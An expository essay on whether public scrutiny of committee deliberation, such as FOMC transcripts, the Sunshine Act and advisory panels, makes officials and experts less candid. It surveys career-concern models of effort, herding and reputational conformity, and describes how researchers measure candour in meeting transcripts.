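# Whether public deliberation makes officials and experts less candid

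## What is claimed, and the forms that publicity takes

Many public decisions come out of discussion among a small group of officials or experts. A central bank committee argues about the economy before it sets interest rates, and a panel of scientists argues about trial results before it advises on a new drug. Outsiders can learn about such discussions by attending, reading minutes or a transcript, seeing how each member voted, or obtaining the records years later. *Publicity* means any arrangement that lets people outside the room learn who said what.

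The usual case for publicity is that it makes officials accountable. Critics have long objected that it also makes officials' discussions worse, because people are less candid when they expect an audience. *Candour* is how closely what a person says in a discussion matches what they believe, including their doubts and tentative views. By this definition, committee members can be honest in the ordinary sense and still lack candour if they keep their doubts to themselves.

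### The objection and the reply

The best-known statement of the objection comes from Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve. In 1993 the House Banking Committee was considering a bill that would have required the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), the twelve-member body that sets American monetary policy, to release a videotape and a verbatim transcript of its proceedings within 60 days (Los Angeles Times, *Banking & Finance*, 1993). Greenspan told the House committee that FOMC members test new ideas on one another, reject many of them, and change their views as evidence emerges. He argued that this could not work if members had to worry that their "half-thought-through, but nonetheless potentially valuable, notions" would soon be public. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) quotes the passage as it appears in *Publicity of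 Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008).

Greenspan's reasoning can be taken a little further. A committee is useful because its members know different things and can correct one another. Members offer unfinished ideas to find out whether they are any good. If an idea fails, the group loses a few minutes, but under publicity the speaker also acquires a permanent record of having been wrong. If it succeeds, most of the benefit goes to the group. Publicity therefore makes failure worse for the speaker without adding much to the reward for success, so unfinished ideas should be the first to disappear. Outsiders would find the loss hard to notice because transcripts don't show what members decided not to mention.

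Part of Greenspan's case was narrower than this. In his prepared testimony of 13 October, Greenspan (1993) warned that members would lose access to confidential information from foreign central banks and private firms, and that they would avoid any view that might unsettle financial markets. He thought that delaying the record's release would reduce the second problem but not remove it. These are serious points about a central bank, but they have little bearing on a panel whose words do not move markets, whereas the worry about half-formed ideas applies to almost any group. Greenspan was also defending his institution against a bill he strongly opposed, and he was making a prediction without comparing meetings with and without publicity.

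The opposing claim is that scrutiny improves what people say. Hansen and colleagues summarise it as the view that accountability makes policy makers work harder and behave better, and they call the first part the *discipline effect*. A member who expects outsiders to judge their contribution has a reason to prepare for the meeting and bring more evidence to it. The same expectation should discourage members from making claims that a reader could easily check and find false, or from arguing on a friend's behalf. Even the European Central Bank (ECB), which Hansen and colleagues describe as the least transparent of the large central banks, has said publicly that scrutiny strengthens decision makers' incentives to fulfil their mandates.

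Greenspan accepted that a democracy should make policy in the open except where openness prevents an institution from doing its job. The two sides disagree mainly about how often that exception applies, which depends on how publicity affects discussion in practice.

### Four different outcomes

Suppose a committee member suspects that the staff's forecast is too optimistic, but cannot yet explain why. Publicity might lead her to do any of the following:

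- She says nothing about it (withholding).
- She says that she finds the forecast convincing (misstating).
- She spends an evening with the data and arrives with a written statement of her doubts (preparing).
- She telephones two colleagues the day before, tells them what she thinks, and stays quiet in the meeting (voicing the view elsewhere, or *displacement*).

People on both sides of the argument often confuse candor with spontaneity. Greenspan said that disclosure would turn FOMC meetings into "a series of bland, written presentations" (quoted in *A Corollary of Accountability*, Todd's 2016 history of the committee's communications). Bland and written are different complaints, because a written presentation can contain every doubt its author has, and may express them better than an improvised one would.

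Members are less candid only when they withhold or misstate what they think. Preparing remarks does neither in itself, though it can lead members to withhold unfinished thoughts if they come to feel that such thoughts do not belong in a prepared text. Members who read from scripts may also not respond to each other, which is a separate problem that can arise even when everyone is sincere.

Displacement is an awkward case because the member has still told someone what she believes. The public loses out, because it sees a meeting without the real argument, and so does any colleague she did not telephone. At a hearing six days after Greenspan's testimony, David Mullins, the Federal Reserve's vice chairman, suggested that fear of headlines might push the important work to the sidelines, where fewer people could take part, and that the public could end up learning less about policy than before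 (Mullins 1993).

The distinction also matters for reading the evidence, because a reader cannot tell from the transcript of a formal meeting whether a member suppressed a doubt or voiced it over the telephone the day before.

### Timing, attribution and completeness

"Transparency" can mean a camera in the room or an archive that opens after a generation, and there is no reason to expect both to have the same effect. The features that seem to matter most are timing, attribution (whether the published remark or vote carries a person's name), and completeness (from a one-paragraph summary to a full recording).

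The Federal Trade Commission, a regulator with five commissioners, is an example of live publicity. Center for Effective Government's *Government in the Sunshine Act* lists it among the bodies that must open their meetings by default. The FOMC's minutes are an example of publicity after a few weeks, and Money and Banking's *FOMC Communication* dates the current three-week interval to 2004. The ECB is an example of publicity after years. According to Hansen and colleagues, its governing council's minutes from before 2015 are due for release after 30 years. The FOMC's transcripts are released after five years, a form of *delayed disclosure* that the committee adopted after the events of 1993. Todd points out that the wait can be six years because the Federal Reserve releases a whole calendar year of transcripts at once.

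The FOMC is a useful case because it has produced several kinds of record of the same sort of meeting.

| Record | Delay | Names | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission open meeting | None | Speakers are in view | Everything, apart from portions that an exemption covers |
| FOMC minutes | About three weeks | On votes, not on views | Summary |
| FOMC memorandum of discussion (1967–1976) | About five years | On votes and views | Detailed narrative, not word for word |
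| FOMC transcripts | Five to six years | On every remark | Close to verbatim |

The minutes attribute only some things to named members. Critics said in 1993 that members escaped accountability because the minutes did not reveal who had voiced which view. Greenspan replied that the record gave each member's vote by name and the reasons for it. According to a Federal Reserve page, the transcripts may omit a very small amount of confidential information about foreign officials, businesses and identifiable people.

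These features tend to change together. When the FOMC abolished its memorandum of discussion in 1976, it replaced a long document that named speakers and appeared late with a short, anonymous one that appeared promptly. Todd reports that the memorandum for a meeting in early 1976 ran to 123 pages, while the new record for January 1977 ran to 31 and relied on phrases such as "a number of members felt". Bodies seem to protect their members by removing names and detail if they publish quickly, or by waiting if they publish everything. A before-and-after comparison of a single reform will therefore often capture several changes at once, and it may be hard to tell which of them mattered.

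### The Government in the Sunshine Act

The main American statute on public access to federal agencies' meetings is the Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976. It is an *open-meeting law*, which requires public bodies to announce their meetings and let the public attend, with listed exceptions. All fifty states had such laws by 1977, according to a note in the *Duke Law Journal* that year, *The Government in the Sunshine Act*, which sets out the federal provisions in detail.

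The Sunshine Act applies to agencies headed by a "collegial" body of two or more members, most of whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms, but not to agencies under a single administrator. It also covers any subdivision with authority to act for the agency, including a panel that only makes recommendations. Congress expected the Act to cover 47 agencies. Bull (2014) puts the number at about 70 in *Government in the Sunshine Act*, a recommendation of the Administrative Conference of the United States, which studies how agencies work.

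The duty applies when an agency holds a "meeting", which means that at least a quorum (the number of members needed to act for the agency) deliberates in a way that determines or results in official business. A conference call can count because the place does not matter, but a chance encounter with passing references to work does not count. The agency must announce the meeting at least seven days ahead in the *Federal Register*, the government's official gazette, and must let the public watch. The Act does not give the public a right to speak.

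An agency may close a meeting, or part of one, if openness would be likely to disclose matters under any of ten exemptions:

1. classified matters of national defence or foreign policy;
2. internal personnel rules and practices;
3. matters that another statute keeps confidential;
4. trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information;
5. an accusation of crime or a formal censure;
6. personal information, where disclosure would clearly be an unwarranted invasion of privacy;
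7. certain law-enforcement investigation records;
8. reports on the condition of banks and other financial institutions;
9. information whose early release would encourage financial speculation, endanger a financial institution or frustrate a proposed agency action;
10. subpoenas, litigation and formal adjudication.

The exemptions are permissive. An agency that could close a meeting must still ask whether the public interest favours opening it.

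None of the ten exemptions protects a discussion merely because it is frank or preliminary. By contrast, the Freedom of Information Act, the 1966 law on access to government documents, allows agencies to withhold many internal memoranda. *The Government in the Sunshine Act* explains that if members discuss such a memorandum at a meeting, the discussion must be open unless one of the exemptions covers the memorandum's contents. A doubt that a commissioner could keep confidential in a memorandum can therefore become public if the commissioner raises it before a quorum.

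The Act does not cover conversations among fewer members than a quorum, or *notational voting*, in which members circulate papers and record their votes in writing without meeting. Two commissioners may therefore talk freely on a five-member commission with a quorum of three, but not on a three-member commission, where two make a quorum. Congress knew about both exemptions. Florida's attorney general urged it to cover any conversation between two members, as his own state's law did, but it declined. The *Duke Law Journal* note defended the looser rule on grounds of efficiency and predicted that written business would limit itself, since controversial questions would force members into oral debate. Transparency advocates have been more worried about written business, and Bull reports that some agencies dispose of most of their matters on paper.

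### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

Panels that only give advice come under an older statute, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. It covers committees that advise the executive branch, unless all their members are federal employees. These include many outside expert panels, such as those that advise the Food and Drug Administration on new medicines. The agency being advised must announce meetings in advance in the *Federal Register*, open them to the public and keep detailed minutes. Members of the public may also file statements.

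Originally, a committee could close its meetings only under the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act. Those exemptions were designed for documents and suited meetings poorly, so Congress used the Sunshine Act to apply the ten exemptions listed above to meetings instead. Government regulations also let members meet in private to gather information, analyse the issues or draft position papers for a later public session.

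### Why the early stage of discussion matters most

That allowance for preparatory work suggests that the objection is strongest for *exploratory discussion*, in which members test ideas and evidence before anyone has to take a position. At the *decision stage*, members state a position, defend it and vote. When this stage is public, they have to stand behind a position they have already settled on, and even Greenspan presented the FOMC's named votes and published reasons as a strength of its system.

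Exploration is different because what a member says is a poor guide to what that member will conclude. Mullins described part of deliberation as thinking out loud. He told the House committee that much of a central banker's job is to worry about unlikely but very costly events, and that published talk of worst cases would draw attention out of proportion to its effect on policy. He also feared that members who speak "to the record rather than to each other" would settle too quickly on the status quo. The discipline effect makes up for less of the loss here, because members can prepare opening statements but not replies to ideas a colleague has just raised.

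However, outsiders also have the most to learn from the early stage, because by the time of the vote the group may have dropped options that a critic would have wanted it to consider. Congress had a similar concern in 1976, when it defined "meeting" to include the discussion leading up to a decision as well as its announcement.

The scope of that definition has been uncertain ever since. Earlier drafts covered any discussion that "concerned" agency business, while the final text requires deliberations that "determine or result in" the conduct or disposition of that business. In 1984 the Supreme Court read the final text narrowly in *FCC v. ITT World Communications*, allowing informal background talks in which members clarify the issues and air different views. Thirty years later, several officials told Bull they were still unsure whether members could hold a brainstorming session.

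In 1984 the Administrative Conference recommended that agency members should have some opportunity to discuss broad policies and priorities in closed meetings while their thinking was preliminary. In 1995 a special committee of the Conference suggested a trial lasting five to seven years. Members of participating agencies could meet in private if they published a detailed summary within five days, and in return they would stop using notational voting on important substantive matters. The Conference closed temporarily soon afterwards, and its full assembly never considered the plan. In 2014 the Conference was still interested in a trial, saying it would provide evidence about whether private meetings improve collegiality without undermining the purpose of the Act.

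## Why speaking in public could change what experts say

Economists have turned both the objection and the reply into formal models. Most of these rest on *career concerns*, a speaker's interest in what outsiders will conclude about her ability. A good reputation may bring a better job later or, as Hansen and colleagues point out, just the satisfaction of being seen as an expert. Outsiders cannot observe ability directly, so they infer it from what they can see, and a speaker who knows this has a reason to choose words that make her seem able. This can lead her to work harder, conform or exaggerate, depending on what she knows about herself and what the audience eventually finds out.

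### Effort

In Bengt Holmström's original 1982 model, a worker and her potential employers are equally unsure how able she is. She wants high future wages, which depend on employers' estimate of her ability. Employers see only her output, which combines ability, effort and luck. Because they cannot tell these apart, extra effort makes her look more able. Employers expect this effort and allow for it, so they are not misled, but a worker who slacked off would look less able than she is.

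Hansen and colleagues give the result as an equation:

g′(a) = Σ βˢ · h_ε / (h_t + s·h_ε), summed over future periods s = 1, 2, 3, …

The left-hand side is the burden of a little more effort. On the right, β is the weight the worker puts on the future, h_t is how precisely outsiders already know her ability, and h_ε is how precisely one period's output reveals it. Publicity raises h_ε, so effort rises. On the FOMC, effort would mostly mean studying the economy between meetings.

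Hansen and colleagues infer that publicity should raise effort most among people early in their careers. This is usually right, but the effect can be small for people outsiders know almost nothing about. If we consider only the next period and ignore discounting, the incentive to work is h_ε / (h_t + h_ε). If publicity triples h_ε from 1 to 3, the incentive rises from 0.10 to 0.25 for a veteran with h_t = 9, and from 0.50 to 0.75 for a newcomer with h_t = 1. For a complete unknown with h_t = 0.1, it rises only from 0.91 to 0.97, because outsiders would have relied heavily on even weak evidence about her. At any given level of publicity, newcomers still always have a stronger incentive to work than veterans.

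It is also unclear how much effort matters on a committee with good support. Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, treat effort as secondary at the FOMC, whose members have strong staffs and deal with questions important enough to prepare for anyway. Effort might matter more on a panel of part-time volunteers.

### Herding

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, modeled an audience that judges decisions, whereas the audience in Holmström's model judges output. Two managers choose, one after the other, whether to invest in the same kind of project. Each has a private signal about whether the project is good, which is informative if she is smart and noise if she is dumb, but neither knows which she is. The market sees both choices and the eventual profit, and the managers care only about what the market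 then thinks of them. Scharfstein and Stein found that the second manager may copy the first and ignore substantive information of her own.

They believed herding required smart managers to make correlated mistakes, so that two managers who are wrong together look better than one who is wrong alone. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that herding doesn't require this correlation, except in a special case that the original paper assumed. It is enough that the managers don't know their own ability and that one answer looks more likely than the other from the start. The example below uses these simpler conditions.

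### Three reviewers

Suppose three engineers review a design. Before they begin, they and their audience all put the probability that it is safe at 0.8 (the *prior*). Each reviewer carries out her own analysis, which comes out "safe" or "unsafe". With probability 0.5, a reviewer is competent and her analysis is always right. Otherwise, her analysis is equally likely to come out either way. She does not know which kind of reviewer she is. The three report at the same time and under their own names, and everyone later learns whether the design was safe.

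Suppose that a reviewer's analysis comes out "unsafe" and that she cares only about looking competent.

1. An analysis is right with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.
2. A safe design produces her result with probability 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20, counting the prior, and an unsafe design with probability 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15. She therefore puts "safe" at 0.20 / 0.35, or about 57%.
3. If the audience takes reports at face value, a reviewer who turns out to be right is competent with probability 0.5 / 0.75, or two-thirds. One who turns out to be wrong is certainly not competent.
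4. By reporting "unsafe" she can expect a reputation of 0.43 × 2/3, or about 0.29. By reporting "safe" she can expect 0.57 × 2/3, or about 0.38.

So she reports "safe". Her colleagues reason the same way, and a reviewer whose analysis came out "safe" has even more reason to report it. All three report "safe" whatever their analyses found, and an audience that understands this learns nothing from the reports.

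Suppose all three analyses came out "unsafe". The probability that a design is unsafe and gets this result is 0.2 × 0.75³, or 0.0844, and the probability that it is safe and gets this result is 0.8 × 0.25³, or 0.0125. The probability that this design is unsafe is therefore 0.0844 / 0.0969, or about 87%. The panel as a whole has strong evidence of danger, but each member, looking only at her own analysis, still thinks the design is probably safe. If the panel stopped any design that was more likely unsafe than safe, honest reports would catch about 42% of unsafe designs (0.75³), whereas the conforming panel catches none. Honest reports would wrongly stop fewer than 2% of safe designs.

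Reviewers who care only about the decision would report truthfully. If all three do so, the panel stops the design only when every report is "unsafe", because two "unsafe" reports and one "safe" report still leave a 57% chance that the design is safe. A reviewer's report can therefore change the outcome only if both her colleagues report "unsafe". If she also found "unsafe", the design is 87% likely to be unsafe, so she wants to stop it and reports "unsafe". If she found "safe", that probability is only 43%, so she doesn't want to stop it and reports "safe". Reviewers with the same evidence and belief thus give different reports depending on whether they want their own report or the panel's decision to be right.

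The reviewer who wants to be right is truthful when she says the design is more likely safe than not. But she withholds that her analysis lowered her confidence from 80% to 57%, which her colleagues needed to know. Asking for a percentage would not help either. A reviewer whose analysis came out "safe" would say 92%, and this reviewer would do better to say the same, because answering 57% would reveal that her analysis came out "unsafe".

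### Changing the prior

In a symmetric case like this one, Ottaviani and Sørensen's condition for honest reporting is that the prior lies between one minus the accuracy of an analysis and that accuracy, which here means between 0.25 and 0.75.

| Prior that the design is safe | Belief in "safe" after an "unsafe" analysis | Belief in "safe" after a "safe" analysis | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8% | 43% | Always "unsafe" |
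| 0.5 | 25% | 75% | What the analysis found |
| 0.7 | 44% | 88% | What the analysis found |
| 0.8 | 57% | 92% | Always "safe" |

Conformity disappears when the question is fairly open. When everyone already suspects the design, it reverses direction, and a reviewer with good news keeps it to herself. Career concerns therefore push reviewers towards whatever answer the audience already thinks likely, rather than making them complacent or alarmist in general.

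Speaking in turn can bring conformity back. With a prior of 0.7, three reviewers who report simultaneously are honest. If they speak in turn and the first says "safe", the others put "safe" at 88%, which is outside the range in which they report honestly. A second reviewer whose analysis came out "unsafe" puts it back at 70%, so she says "safe", and so does the third. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that a long enough sequence of speakers ends in herding whatever the initial prior. In Meade and Stasavage's model of the FOMC, members also speak one after another.

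People can also copy one another when they have no career concerns. In what economists call *statistical herding*, each person wants only to make the right choice for herself, sees what earlier people chose, and rationally gives their choices more weight than her own information. Later speakers who agree with earlier ones may therefore be learning from them rather than protecting their reputations. To attribute the agreement to publicity, a researcher has to show that people agree more when outsiders can watch.

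### Seeing what experts did and seeing how it turned out

So far, the audience has seen both the expert's report and the truth. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, considers the two separately. An expert acts on behalf of a principal, such as an employer, an investor or the public. Neither knows how able the expert is. The expert receives a private signal about the state of the world, chooses an action, and wants the principal to think well of her. The principal sees either only whether the action succeeded, or the action as well.

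Prat's numerical example can be illustrated with an analyst who must say whether a crisis is coming (the story is added here). There is a 50% chance that a crisis is coming and, separately, a 50% chance that the analyst is good. A good analyst always receives a "crisis" signal when a crisis is coming, but when none is coming she is equally likely to receive "crisis" or "no crisis". A bad analyst is always equally likely to receive either signal. An analyst who receives a "crisis" signal is therefore more likely to be good (probability 3/5) than one who receives "no crisis" (probability 1/3).

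If the principal sees the forecast and takes it at face value, predicting a crisis is safer for the analyst. An analyst who predicts a crisis is good with probability 2/3 if it comes and 1/2 if it does not. An analyst who predicts calm is good with probability 0 if a crisis comes and 1/2 if it does not. Analysts whose signal is "no crisis" therefore predict a crisis too. The forecasts become worthless, so the principal is right half the time and learns nothing about who is good. If she sees only whether the analyst was right, the analyst does best by following the signal. The forecast is then right with probability 5/8, and the principal learns something about the analyst's ability from whether it was right. She therefore makes better decisions and learns more about the analyst when she does not see the forecast itself.

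This does not always happen. Prat derives an exact condition, which depends on whether one signal is *much* better news about ability than the other. If it is not, experts follow their signals even when the principal watches, so watching has no downside for her and helps her judge them. The condition also makes a promise of secrecy hard to keep, because once the expert has acted, the principal always benefits from looking, and she benefits most in the cases where she should have promised not to look.

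Prat also considers a principal who may never learn the outcome, and finds that this makes conformity worse, because only the fear of being proved wrong deters it. In the reviewer example, if the prior probability of "safe" is 0.6, a reviewer whose analysis came out "unsafe" believes there is a 33% chance that "safe" is correct. She reports honestly if the truth will come out. If it never will, the audience judges her by her report alone. Reviewers who say "safe" are competent with probability 0.55 and those who say "unsafe" with probability 0.44, so she says "safe".

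He concludes that institutions should not reveal an action before its consequences are visible. He notes that all of the thirty or more countries with open-government codes allowed some short-term secrecy while a decision was in progress. Publishing transcripts after five years fits this advice much better than publishing minutes after three weeks, because after five years readers already know what happened to the economy.

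Safety reviews fit it less well, because nobody finds out what a rejected design would have done. Suppose a single reviewer makes the final decision, the prior is 0.4, and her analysis came out "safe". If she reports that, the design gets built, people learn whether it was safe, and her expected reputation is 0.44. If she says "unsafe", nobody can check, and the audience rates her at 0.55. She therefore rejects a design that she thinks is probably safe, though she would have been honest if both answers could be checked.

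### United fronts

*On Committees of Experts* (Visser and Swank, 2007) models a committee whose members talk before voting on whether to adopt a project or keep the status quo. As with the three reviewers, a competent member learns the truth while an incompetent one receives only noise, and nobody, including the member herself, knows which she is. Members care about both the project and their reputations. The public sees the decision but not how the project turns out.

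In Visser and Swank's model, competent committee members all see the same truth, so open disagreement proves that at least one member is incompetent. Suppose there are two members, each with a 0.5 chance of being competent. The public would put each member's chance of competence at 0.60 if it knew that their private views had matched, and at 0.33 if it knew they had clashed. Once the committee has decided, both members therefore want to hide any disagreement, even the one whose view prevailed. The 2005 working version of the paper quotes a former Federal Reserve vice chairman, who said members should argue in meetings "but close ranks in public".

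Reputation can also distort the decision. Suppose the project is worth adopting only if both members' information favours it. Adoption then shows that they agreed, which puts each member's reputation at 0.60, while keeping the status quo may mean that they disagreed, which puts it at 0.45. Members who care enough about their reputations will sometimes adopt a bad project because adopting it makes them look competent. This pushes the committee towards the *less* expected decision. Reputation had the opposite effect on the three reviewers, whose audience saw individual reports. In a larger committee with an odd number of members, the distortion vanishes if the project is worth adopting exactly when a simple majority of signals favour it, because adoption and rejection then imply the same average level of agreement.

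Visser and Swank find that committee members who care about their reputations to the same degree can share all their information truthfully behind closed doors and conceal their differences afterwards. When some care much more than others, members have an incentive to mislead one another, and those who care most overstate the case for the project. Making the discussion itself public threatens this private exchange, because members who want to present a united front must then start doing so earlier. They may also move the real discussion elsewhere. *How committees of experts interact with the outside world* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2007) presents a model in which transparent committees do this by holding pre-meetings.

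Meeting in private doesn't remove every audience, however, because experts may still worry about what their colleagues in the room think of them. Visser and Swank recall Irving Janis's account of the American plan to invade Cuba in 1961. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian working in the White House, had serious doubts but hesitated to raise them in closed meetings because he feared that senior officials would find it presumptuous in a college professor. Visser and Swank also concede that some audiences don't punish disagreement. An academic adviser, for example, may want to look like an independent thinker and would then benefit from dissenting in public.

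### Experts who know how good they are

The conformity results mostly assume that experts do not know their own ability. Real experts usually have some idea, and this can change the prediction completely. In another version of the earlier example, the prior is still 0.8, but each reviewer knows whether she is competent.

If the truth will come out, the problem of the silent panel disappears. A competent reviewer who sees "unsafe" knows that she is right and says so. An incompetent reviewer knows that her analysis is worthless, so she relies on the prior. If she says "safe", she has an 80% chance of being right and looking like an average reviewer, which gives her an expected reputation of 0.40. Saying "unsafe" would make her look brilliant if she were right, but the chance of that is only 20%, so her expected reputation would be 0.20. She therefore says "safe", and the panel hears warnings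 only from competent reviewers who have seen "unsafe".

If the truth will never come out, incompetent reviewers have a reason to bluff. If they always said "safe", the audience would conclude that anyone who said "unsafe" must be competent, so some incompetent reviewers would start saying "unsafe". In equilibrium, they say it 20% of the time, as often as competent reviewers do, and half of all warnings come from people who know nothing. This panel therefore gives too many warnings, whereas the panel of reviewers who were unsure of themselves gave none.

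According to Hansen and colleagues' summary of a 2006 paper by Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen, experts who don't know how able they are conform to what was already believed, while experts who know their ability well may exaggerate their findings to look confident. Publicity strengthens whichever tendency is present.

Levy (2007), in *Decision making in committees*, applies the idea to voting. In her model, committee members know their own ability and want to improve their reputations. When the public sees only the committee's decision, members lean towards the option that the voting rule already favours. If a reform needs a supermajority, for example, they vote against it more often than they otherwise would. This effect disappears if individual votes are public, and the committee becomes more likely to accept reforms. Hansen and colleagues describe the result as more frequent contrarian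 behaviour under transparency. In Levy's model, secrecy can still produce better decisions than open voting when combined with the right voting rule.

If the public sees only the decision, Levy predicts a committee that resists change too much, while Visser and Swank predict one that adopts too many unlikely projects. The committee members in the two models differ in what they know about themselves, and those in Levy's model do not pool their information before voting. To predict what a real committee will do, one has to know what its members know about themselves and whether they pool their information, which may be hard to find out.

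### Looking loyal or unbiased

An audience may care more about whose side a speaker is on than about how clever she is. In David Stasavage's 2007 model, representatives know more than their constituents about the effects of a policy. The constituents are unsure whether their representative shares their interests, and she wants them to think she does. If they can hear her, she takes the position they already favour, even when she knows something that should change their minds, so they learn nothing from the debate. In private she can use what she knows more freely, but she is also freer to serve interests that are not theirs.

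In a 2001 model by Stephen Morris, the adviser has better motives, because she wants what the decision maker wants. But the decision maker suspects that she may be biased towards one answer. Giving advice that a biased adviser would also give damages her credibility, which she needs to be useful next time. She may therefore avoid giving that advice even when it is true. A reviewer with past ties to industry who finds that a product is safe could face this problem, as could a known critic who finds a real fault. Iaryczower and colleagues note that in both models the wish to please can become strong enough that no information gets through.

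The same pressure can improve decisions when members really are biased. Iaryczower and colleagues describe members who suppress their policy preferences to look competent and unbiased, which they call *mimicking*. They estimate that on the FOMC its benefits outweigh the harm from the other distortions. Name-Correa and Yildirim (2019) reach a similar conclusion about committee members who fear that interested observers will blame them for an unfavourable vote. They find that a moderate fear can improve the collective decision, although each member dislikes it, and that open voting is especially attractive when members are very biased. When the fear is too strong, secret voting works better. A mimicking member misstates her view, so publicity can improve a committee's decisions while making it less candid.

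### What to look for

People whose reputations are still unsettled should react most to speaking in public. Hansen and colleagues expect inexperienced members to change more than experienced ones, both in how much they prepare and in how far they conform. They cite a 2000 study by Hong, Kubik and Solomon, which found that inexperienced equity analysts strayed less from the consensus forecast than experienced ones. This fits the theory, although the study compared analysts by experience and did not compare levels of publicity. Members who are close to retirement, or whose careers do not depend on the panel's audience, should change little.

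Extra effort should show up in the parts of a meeting that members can prepare for. Conformity should show up once a likely answer has emerged, either from what members already believed or from what earlier speakers said. This complicates the claim that exploratory discussion is the most fragile stage. When a question is open, even career-minded reviewers have reason to say what they found. The risk of conformity is greatest when speaking candidly means questioning an answer that most people already accept, which may happen early or late in a meeting. But exploration also encourages conformity, because speakers are unsure whether their half-formed ideas are any good, and nobody is likely to find out whether an abandoned idea was right.

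The direction of the change depends on the audience. In public, experts should warn less about a design that outsiders trust and more about one they distrust. Confident experts should become bolder, particularly where nobody can check their claims. Experts should also conform more when their views are published before the outcome is known than when they are published afterwards.

A fall in open disagreement is weaker evidence of reduced candor than it looks, because the discipline effect would also reduce disagreement. Two reviewers who are each right 75% of the time will agree in about 63% of cases. If publicity raises their accuracy to 90% by making them prepare better, they will agree in 82% of cases, even if neither holds anything back.

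## How researchers measure candour

To measure candour directly, a researcher would have to compare what a person said with what that person believed. Usually the researcher has only what the person said. Comparing open meetings with closed ones is even harder, because closed meetings seldom leave a detailed record. The FOMC is a rare exception, because its staff taped meetings to help them write the minutes and kept typed transcripts while members believed that no verbatim record survived. Much of the research therefore concerns this committee, and researchers built most of the measures below for its transcripts.

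### Votes and voiced dissent

Formal votes are easy to observe but are a poor guide to what committee members believe. Baerg and Lowe (2018) note that central bank committees often vote by consensus, so votes vary little and are hard to use to infer what individual members want. Tsang and Yang (2025), in *Agree to Disagree*, count only 6.9% of FOMC votes between 1976 and 2018 as votes against the decision.

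Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, used transcripts from 1989 to 1997 to study what members said before they voted. She coded each member's response to the interest rate Greenspan proposed as −1 for wanting a lower rate, 0 for agreeing and 1 for wanting a higher one. Some of the 1,205 stated preferences came from non-voters, since up to nineteen people take part in the discussion but only twelve vote. Non-voters disagreed with Greenspan 19.3% of the time and voters 11.8% of the time, but only 7.5% of formal votes were dissents. The disagreement rates are corrected from 34% and 28% in the original article, so older citations may overstate the gap between stated disagreement and formal dissent.

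Voters objected to the proposed rate about 86 times and cast about 55 dissenting votes. The gap between objections and dissents was probably wider than this, because the same vote also covered the committee's leaning on future rate changes (the "bias"), and voters objected to 19.1% of Greenspan's proposals on the bias.

Meade suggests several explanations other than insincerity for why members who voice disagreement in meetings still vote yes. Members may vote no only when their disagreement is large. They may think frequent dissents would weaken the institution, or that they should support a chairman who has to defend the decision before Congress. They may also speak up mainly to influence later meetings. In each case, the member has told her colleagues what she thinks, and only the public gets a false impression of agreement.

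Voiced dissent is also an imperfect measure of candour. Meade measures disagreement with Greenspan's proposal, so if he was good at guessing what the committee would accept, she would find little disagreement even among perfectly candid members. The difference between voters and non-voters is also hard to interpret. Having a vote might make people more cautious, but the difference could also arise because the non-voters were all presidents of regional Reserve Banks, while the voters included the governors in Washington. Ortiz and Rodrigo (2026), in *Reading the Room with AI*, used a later, automated score of disagreement and found that the same president disagreed as much in years with a vote as in years without one.

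Howes, Dordal I Carreras and colleagues (2025), in *How the Fed Makes Decisions*, avoid the baseline problem by recording each participant's preferred policy and counting how many different policies were preferred. They found two or more in many meetings, although formal dissents were rare. They also found that members who dissented had less influence on later decisions, which gives members a reason to vote with the chair whatever they argued for in the meeting.

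Howes and colleagues describe these participants as speaking candidly, with no expectation that their words would become public. This assumption is doubtful for the early part of their 1966–1990 study period, because until 1976 the committee kept a memorandum of discussion that named speakers. Even a secret transcript shows only what members were willing to say in front of the chair.

### Counting words and turns

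Hansen and colleagues count the words, statements, questions and numbers in each member's remarks at each meeting. They count each turn at speaking as one statement, however short. They separate the *economic discussion*, for which members prepare an assessment in advance, from the *policy discussion*, in which members respond to the chairman's proposal.

Researchers can count turns, numbers and questions without judging what anybody meant, but interpreting the counts requires judgement. Fewer and longer turns suggest that members are reading out prepared remarks instead of replying to one another. More numbers suggest that members have prepared more, although they can also copy figures from the staff briefing. Before the committee knew about the transcripts, the average member took about six turns in the policy discussion. Fewer turns than that would mean less conversation, but not necessarily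 less candour. The number of questions is perhaps the most useful measure of exploratory discussion, because asking a question is an easy way to raise a doubt that one cannot yet defend.

Changes in record-keeping can also look like changes in behaviour. After 1993 the Federal Reserve began lightly editing the transcripts for readability, and Hansen and colleagues warn that the editors may have removed small interjections. This would reduce the number of turns even if members talked exactly as before. Counts of interruptions are especially vulnerable, since an interruption usually appears in a transcript as a very short turn.

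### Topic models

To study what members talked about, Hansen and colleagues use a *topic model* called latent Dirichlet allocation. A topic is a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. In one topic "inflation" and related words are likely, in another the likely words concern trade. The model treats everything a member says in one part of a meeting as a mixture of topics, so that the probability of finding word v in document d is

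p(d, v) = Σ θ(d, k) · β(k, v), summed over all topics k

where θ(d, k) is the share of topic k in the document and β(k, v) is the probability of the word within that topic. The software estimates both from the transcripts. Researchers choose the number of topics but not their content, and they name the topics afterwards by looking at the likeliest words.

Before running the model, Hansen and colleagues treated phrases such as "labor market" as single terms, dropped very common words and cut the rest to their stems, so that "preference" and "prefers" became the same term. This reduced 24,314 distinct words to 8,206. They dropped "think" because it occurs in so many statements. That makes sense when sorting speech by subject, but it removes one of the most common signs that a speaker is being tentative. They chose a model with 40 topics because it was easier to interpret than one with 70, which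 fitted the data better but gave broadly similar results.

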